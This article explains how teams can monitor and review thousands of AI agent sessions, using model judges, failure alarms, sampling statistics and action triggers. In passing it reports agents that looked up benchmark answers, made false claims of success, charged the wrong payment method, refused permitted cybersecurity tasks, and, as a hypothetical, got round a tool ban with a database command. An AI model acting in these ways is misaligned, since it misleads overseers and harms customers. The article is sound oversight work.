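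Two other studies tested signals as alarms during a run. Neither included a randomly chosen group of runs, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Kumar and colleagues' alarm combined repeated screens with measures such as remarks about changing approach and unexpected changes on the screen. At one setting, it caught 30 of the 71 failures and went off in 19 of the 290 successful runs. About 61% of the flagged runs were failures, compared with 20% of all runs, so a reviewer checking flagged runs would find failures about three times as fast as one choosing runs at random. An alarm based only on the number of steps caught 24 failures with a similar rate of false alarms. The full alarm caught only two of the nine failures on browser tasks, and tended to miss runs that ended quickly with a confident false claim.

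Pan and colleagues applied 31 simple measures, including repeated actions, errors and returns to an earlier page, to agent runs from two sets of web tasks. In the comparison covering four of the five models, stopping runs based on these measures caught 43% of failing runs and wrongly stopped at most 20% of successful ones. Stopping runs at random, under the same 20% limit, would catch at most about 20% of failing runs. When the researchers removed each group of measures in turn, no single group stood out, so this study doesn't establish the value of any one signal adapted from visitors' sessions either.

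None of these experiments tested ways of finding rare, serious acts. More than half of Chen and colleagues' random runs were informative, so even a perfect method could not have doubled that share. A good signal could help far more with an act that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but there is no particular reason to expect loops or errors to provide it. An agent can delete the wrong customer's records in a single step without an error, so a reviewer worried about deletions should search for deletions.

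## Planning a review of many agent sessions

A benchmark score shows how often an agent succeeded but little of what it did. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), at a cost of about $40,000. The logs contained 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers had a language model check the logs of 2,184 runs, about a tenth, for behaviour they had described in written rules.

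On a benchmark of web research tasks, this turned up eight cases in which an agent had found the official answer online, either on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. People still had to read these cases, because in at least two of them the agent kept working without using it.

The model's reading also exposed a flaw in the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service test. The benchmark's official agent came with a file of worked examples that included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and discarded the results. Reading a few dozen runs before paying for the rest might have saved most of that money.

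The discarded runs still contained some alarming mistakes. One agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a simulated customer with a budget of $1,000. Another used the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. A benchmark typically scores such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent declines to act, although a real customer would much prefer the agent to decline.

Some of the rules were useless for telling failed runs from successful ones. On a scientific programming benchmark, the model found tool errors in 98% of the failed runs and in all of the successful ones.

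To check the model, people read 116 runs that it had flagged under three of the rules, and agreed with 87%, 100% and 94% of the flags. They didn't check the runs it hadn't flagged, because it is much harder to confirm that a long log contains no example of something. The eight looked-up answers are therefore a minimum.

### Finding the step that ruined a run

Once reviewers know that a run failed, they need to find where it went wrong. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, collected 170 failed runs and had people mark the critical failure in each, the first error from which the agent never recovered. This took an average of 22 minutes a run, or 62.5 hours in all.

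The researchers then built AgentRx to do the same job. It derives rules from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any company policy and the run so far, then checks each step against those rules. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 T-shirt options available, AgentRx recounts the options in the shop's data. A language model then reads the list of broken rules, with the evidence for each, and picks the critical step.

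| Type of work | Failed runs | Median steps | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The last column slightly overstates AgentRx's performance, because it takes the best of several versions for each type of work. Even so, it comes to about 56% across all 170 runs. The high score on cloud incidents is due in large part to how short those runs are, since a random guess in a three-step run would be right a third of the time. In the web and file tasks, the closest version still missed by 12 steps on average.

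AgentRx sometimes identifies a late symptom as the cause of a failure. In one run, the agent mistakenly acted as if it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of its work around the file. But AgentRx identified the cause as step 51, where a safety filter had blocked the agent. A developer who trusted that diagnosis would have investigated the filter and left the original error unfixed.

All 170 runs had failed, so the study doesn't show whether AgentRx can tell a failed run from a successful one. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost 18 cents a run, compared with 5 cents for the model alone. At $30 an hour, 22 minutes of a person's time costs $11, so it makes sense to get a suggestion from AgentRx and have a person check it.

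### Seven steps, and the refusals that a search missed

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general procedure. The team comes from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations that test AI systems. Their running example is a set of agents that did worse than expected on cybersecurity puzzles.

1. **Decide what the review is for.** The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the low scores.
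2. **Put the logs in a searchable database.** They removed incomplete runs and kept 1,247.
3. **Explore the logs, by hand and with simple software.** Some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. **Narrow the question to something observable.** The question became whether agents were refusing the task, either openly or by drifting into something else.
5. **Build a scanner.** The researchers wrote definitions of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one, and had a model sort the runs. In early trials the model sometimes started solving the puzzle instead of judging the run, so they rewrote its instructions.
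6. **Check the scanner against human labels.**
7. **Use the results.** The team could rerun the refused tasks, for example, or compare refusals between models.

In the third step, the researchers searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but the agents had refused in many other ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these words. Anyone who had stopped there would have counted too few refusals and might have blamed the low scores on a lack of skill.

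In the sixth step, the scanner put 99% of 400 labelled runs in the right category. The researchers still found a gap in their definitions when they read the results. Some agents had given up by declaring a puzzle unsolvable, which the definition of an indirect refusal didn't mention. The researchers added this case and tested the scanner on the same runs again, although new runs would have made a fairer test. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, so a scanner that judges the quality of an agent's work is unlikely to score 99%.

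Dubois and colleagues advise checking both runs that the scanner flagged and runs that it didn't. They don't specify how many to check.

### How well models judge agents' runs

Several recent tests compare models' verdicts with human labels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. It writes criteria from the task before it sees the run, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It marked 1% of the failures as successes in 140 runs labelled by the researchers' own experts, and 8% in 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. Two older judges, in their original form, marked between 22% and 60% of failures as successes.

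The Universal Verifier achieves this by being strict, but it also rejected 32% of the good runs in the first set and 31% in the second. This error rate is acceptable when choosing examples to train an agent on, because a bad example does more harm than a missing one, but it would give human reviewers too many sessions to check. If 800 of 20,000 sessions were failures and the verifier performed as it did on the second set, it would flag about 6,700 sessions, and only 11% of them would be failures. False alarms might be rarer in everyday use if most of the successful runs were simple.

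The human labels weren't perfect either. After the outside annotators saw the judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always because the reasoning described a failure they had missed. Some annotators may also have given in to a confident explanation.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on 931 phone-agent runs labelled by people. The best judge matched the human labels on 90.9% of runs. Pairs of annotators had agreed on 88.4% before discussing their differences, so there was little room to do better. A simple method that showed a model 48 screenshots did as well as most of the elaborate ones. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, and in the hardest cases one model was too lenient and another too strict. A team that switches judge models could therefore see its failure count jump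 even if its agents haven't changed.

A judge model's results also depend on what it is shown. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original correct runs equally often because the request and reply were the same in both. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Real faults are likely to be messier than inserted ones, but a team should at least test its model on good runs as well as bad ones.

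A judge can also check evidence outside the recording. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model tools to inspect files, databases and the screen after an agent had finished. The model rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of success. It also declined to give a verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the test, because it couldn't find enough evidence or its repeated checks disagreed.

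When it had only recordings, the same system agreed with human labels on 87.2% of runs, and on 70.4% of a harder subset. In another set of recorded web tasks, the evidence was inconclusive for 23% of the runs, and the system fell back on its first impression. Wang and colleagues also conclude, in their survey of research on agent logs, that a detailed log doesn't always contain the evidence a reviewer needs. A team that wants to know whether an agent really saved a file should check when the run ends, because someone reviewing the recording a week later may have no way to find out.

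### 20,000 sessions and 120 views

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 sessions a week, and its staff have ten hours to review them. At five minutes per session, they can view 120, or 0.6% of the total. A model reviewer reads all 20,000 and flags 1,000 as possible failures.

The staff pick 60 of the flagged sessions at random and find that 30 are real failures. They also pick 60 of the 19,000 unflagged sessions at random and find one failure. Scaling up each sample separately gives:

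failures caught = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 60 = 500

failures missed = 19,000 × 1 ÷ 60 = about 317

recall = 500 ÷ (500 + 317) = about 61%

The first estimate is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 370 to 630 failures caught. The second is very uncertain because it depends on a single session. One failure in 60 is consistent with a true rate from 0.04% to 8.9%, so the model could have missed as few as 8 failures or as many as 1,700. Even if it caught exactly 500, its recall could be between 23% and 98%.

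Small samples often give wide ranges, though this one is extreme. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with a model's verdict on 87 of 100 runs, which puts the true rate between 79% and 92%. The company's range is much wider because it comes from multiplying a small, uncertain percentage by 19,000.

The staff could misread a sample that happens to contain no failures. If the model had missed 317 failures, a random sample of 60 unflagged sessions would have a 36% chance of containing none of them. The staff might then conclude that the model misses nothing, even though the rule of 3/n would allow for about 950 missed failures.

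The company could instead spend its views in other ways. The table assumes that the estimates above are correct.

| Sessions viewed | Failures the staff would see | Range for failures caught | Range for failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 flagged, 60 unflagged | 31 | 370 to 630 | 8 to 1,700 |
| 120 flagged | About 60 | 410 to 590 | Unknown |
| 120 unflagged | About 2 | Unknown | 40 to 1,120 |

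Viewing only flagged sessions would nearly double the number of failures the staff see, but they would learn nothing about what the model misses. If the model overlooked a whole category of failure, the weekly report would look the same as if that category didn't exist. Many of the extra 30 failures will probably also repeat faults the staff have already seen, which may make them less useful.

Splitting the views is therefore better at first, because the weekly samples can be combined, even though one week's estimate of the missed failures is almost useless. After ten weeks, the staff would have viewed 600 unflagged sessions. If they had found ten failures, the weekly number missed would probably lie between 150 and 580, and recall between about 46% and 77%. Combining the samples works only if neither the agents nor the model reviewer changes much over those weeks. Once the range is narrow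 enough to be useful, the company could shift most of its views to flagged sessions and keep perhaps 20 a week for unflagged ones. A new model or a new type of task would be a reason to return to an even split.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The model was right about 89 of the 120 sessions that the staff checked, or 74%. *PersonaTrail* (2026) checks a judge similarly, using 50 positive and 50 negative verdicts for each of three measures, and finds that it agrees with people 88% to 97% of the time. Such figures describe the checked sample and need weighting before they apply to a different mix of verdicts. Weighting raises the accuracy in the company's case to 96%. But a model that never flagged anything would also be right 96% of the time, because only about 4% of the sessions are failures.

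The staff can also make mistakes. If the one failure they found among the unflagged sessions was really a success, the estimate of missed failures falls from 317 to zero. A second person should check any failure found among these sessions, which would take only a few minutes a week.

The staff should judge the sessions before learning which ones the model flagged. The simplest way to arrange this is to shuffle the 120 sessions together and hide the model's comments. The staff could then read the comments and revise their verdicts, since such comments helped Rosset and colleagues' annotators notice failures. But the model has described problems only in the flagged sessions, so the staff would find extra failures mainly there, and counting these would make recall look better than it is. The company should therefore calculate recall from the first verdicts and use the revised ones to decide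 what to fix.

Five minutes may be enough to decide whether a run failed, but probably not to find out why. At the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, finding the critical step in 30 failures would take 11 hours, more than the weekly budget. The staff could instead diagnose a few failures from each group of similar ones.

At the 5 cents a run that Barke and colleagues paid for a simple reading, having the model read 20,000 sessions would cost $1,000 a week. The ten staff hours would add $300 at $30 an hour. If that is too much, the company could have the model read a random 5,000 sessions instead. This would still be enough to estimate how common the failures are, but the model would catch only about a quarter as many.

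### Rules, triggers and complaints

A random sample of 60 sessions will almost never include a rare disaster, so the company also needs a rule that always sends certain actions to a person. If the rule covered every payment, refund and deletion, and 600 sessions a week contained one, checking each session for just one minute would use up all ten hours. The staff would probably also start approving cases without looking closely, since nearly all of them would be fine. A narrower rule might cover only refunds above a certain amount, payments to someone new and deletions of more than one record.

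Reviewing these actions afterwards may be too late, as it was when the agent couldn't reverse a credit card payment. The rule should stop the agent before it acts. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a web agent whose developers use a separate check for "critical points", steps where an agent should pause and consult the user. But if an agent asks too often, people may stop reading the questions.

A rule also covers only the actions someone thought to list. An agent forbidden to use the "delete customer" tool might get the same result with a database command. In some of its test environments, *Fara-1.5* compares the database before and after a run and has a model judge whether the agent made the changes the task required and no others. This can catch a harmful change nobody anticipated, but not an email sent to the wrong person, which leaves no trace in that database.

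Triggers can reduce the amount of data the company stores. It might keep full screenshots only for runs with a failed tool call, and a brief log for the rest. But then staff who open an unflagged session will find no screenshots and can't tell whether it succeeded. To avoid this, the company could also keep everything for a random 1% of runs, as some websites do. That would give about 200 complete recordings a week, about 190 of them unflagged, which is more than enough for the sample of 60.

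Complaints are the easiest way to find failures, particularly if each one links to the run and step concerned. A reviewer can then go straight to that step and may need only a minute. But the step that annoyed the customer often comes after the one that caused the problem, so the reviewer should start at the linked step and work backwards. In the first of the invented lamp-shop logs, the customer would complain about the agent's report at step 8, but the cause is at step 2.

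Complaints also provide a second check on the model. Suppose customers complain about 40 real failures in a month, and the model had flagged 30 of those runs. Its recall for failures that people complain about is roughly 75%. This check takes no extra work and includes far more failures than the weekly sample of unflagged sessions. Recall for all failures is probably lower, because the failures that customers notice tend to be easier for a model to notice too. A customer who paid $80 instead of $72 for a lamp, for example, might never complain.

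### Written criteria, and a count before the fix

The staff and the model should use the same written criteria. For the lamp shop, a run might fail if the agent bought the wrong item, paid too much, did something the customer hadn't asked for, or reported something false. Reviewers would record separately whether the agent was at fault, since an agent can do everything right and still find the lamp out of stock. Rosset and colleagues give two scores for this reason, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result.

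Rosset and colleagues found that models writing evaluation criteria often added requirements that weren't in the task, then marked agents down for not meeting them. When a model wrote and applied the criteria in one step, it also tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. Having the model write the criteria before it sees the run prevents the tailoring, but a person should still check them for invented requirements.

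Criteria can also be too narrow, as Dubois and colleagues' first definition of an indirect refusal was. Reviewers need a category for sessions that seem wrong but don't fit any definition. When the company changes a definition, it should have the model judge some earlier sessions again. Otherwise a rise in failures may only reflect the new wording.

Before anyone fixes a fault, the company should estimate how many sessions it affects. Suppose 12 of the 30 failures found among the flagged sessions had the same cause, an agent adding text to a box that wasn't empty. That would scale up to about 200 flagged sessions a week, with a range of roughly 110 to 320. Searching all sessions, flagged or not, for boxes that contained more than the agent had typed could give a firmer number. Staff would still need to open some of the matches, and the search could miss other versions of the fault, much as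 the search for "sorry" missed many refusals.

The count may also show that the main problem lies outside the agent, where rewriting the agent's instructions wouldn't fix it. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks.

After one fault is fixed, the agent may still fail because of another. Of the 44 failed web and file runs in Barke and colleagues' collection, 68% contained at least two errors. After the fix, the company should therefore rerun a sample of the 200 tasks in a safe copy of the shop and count how many succeed. If only half do, the fix has saved about 100 sessions a week.
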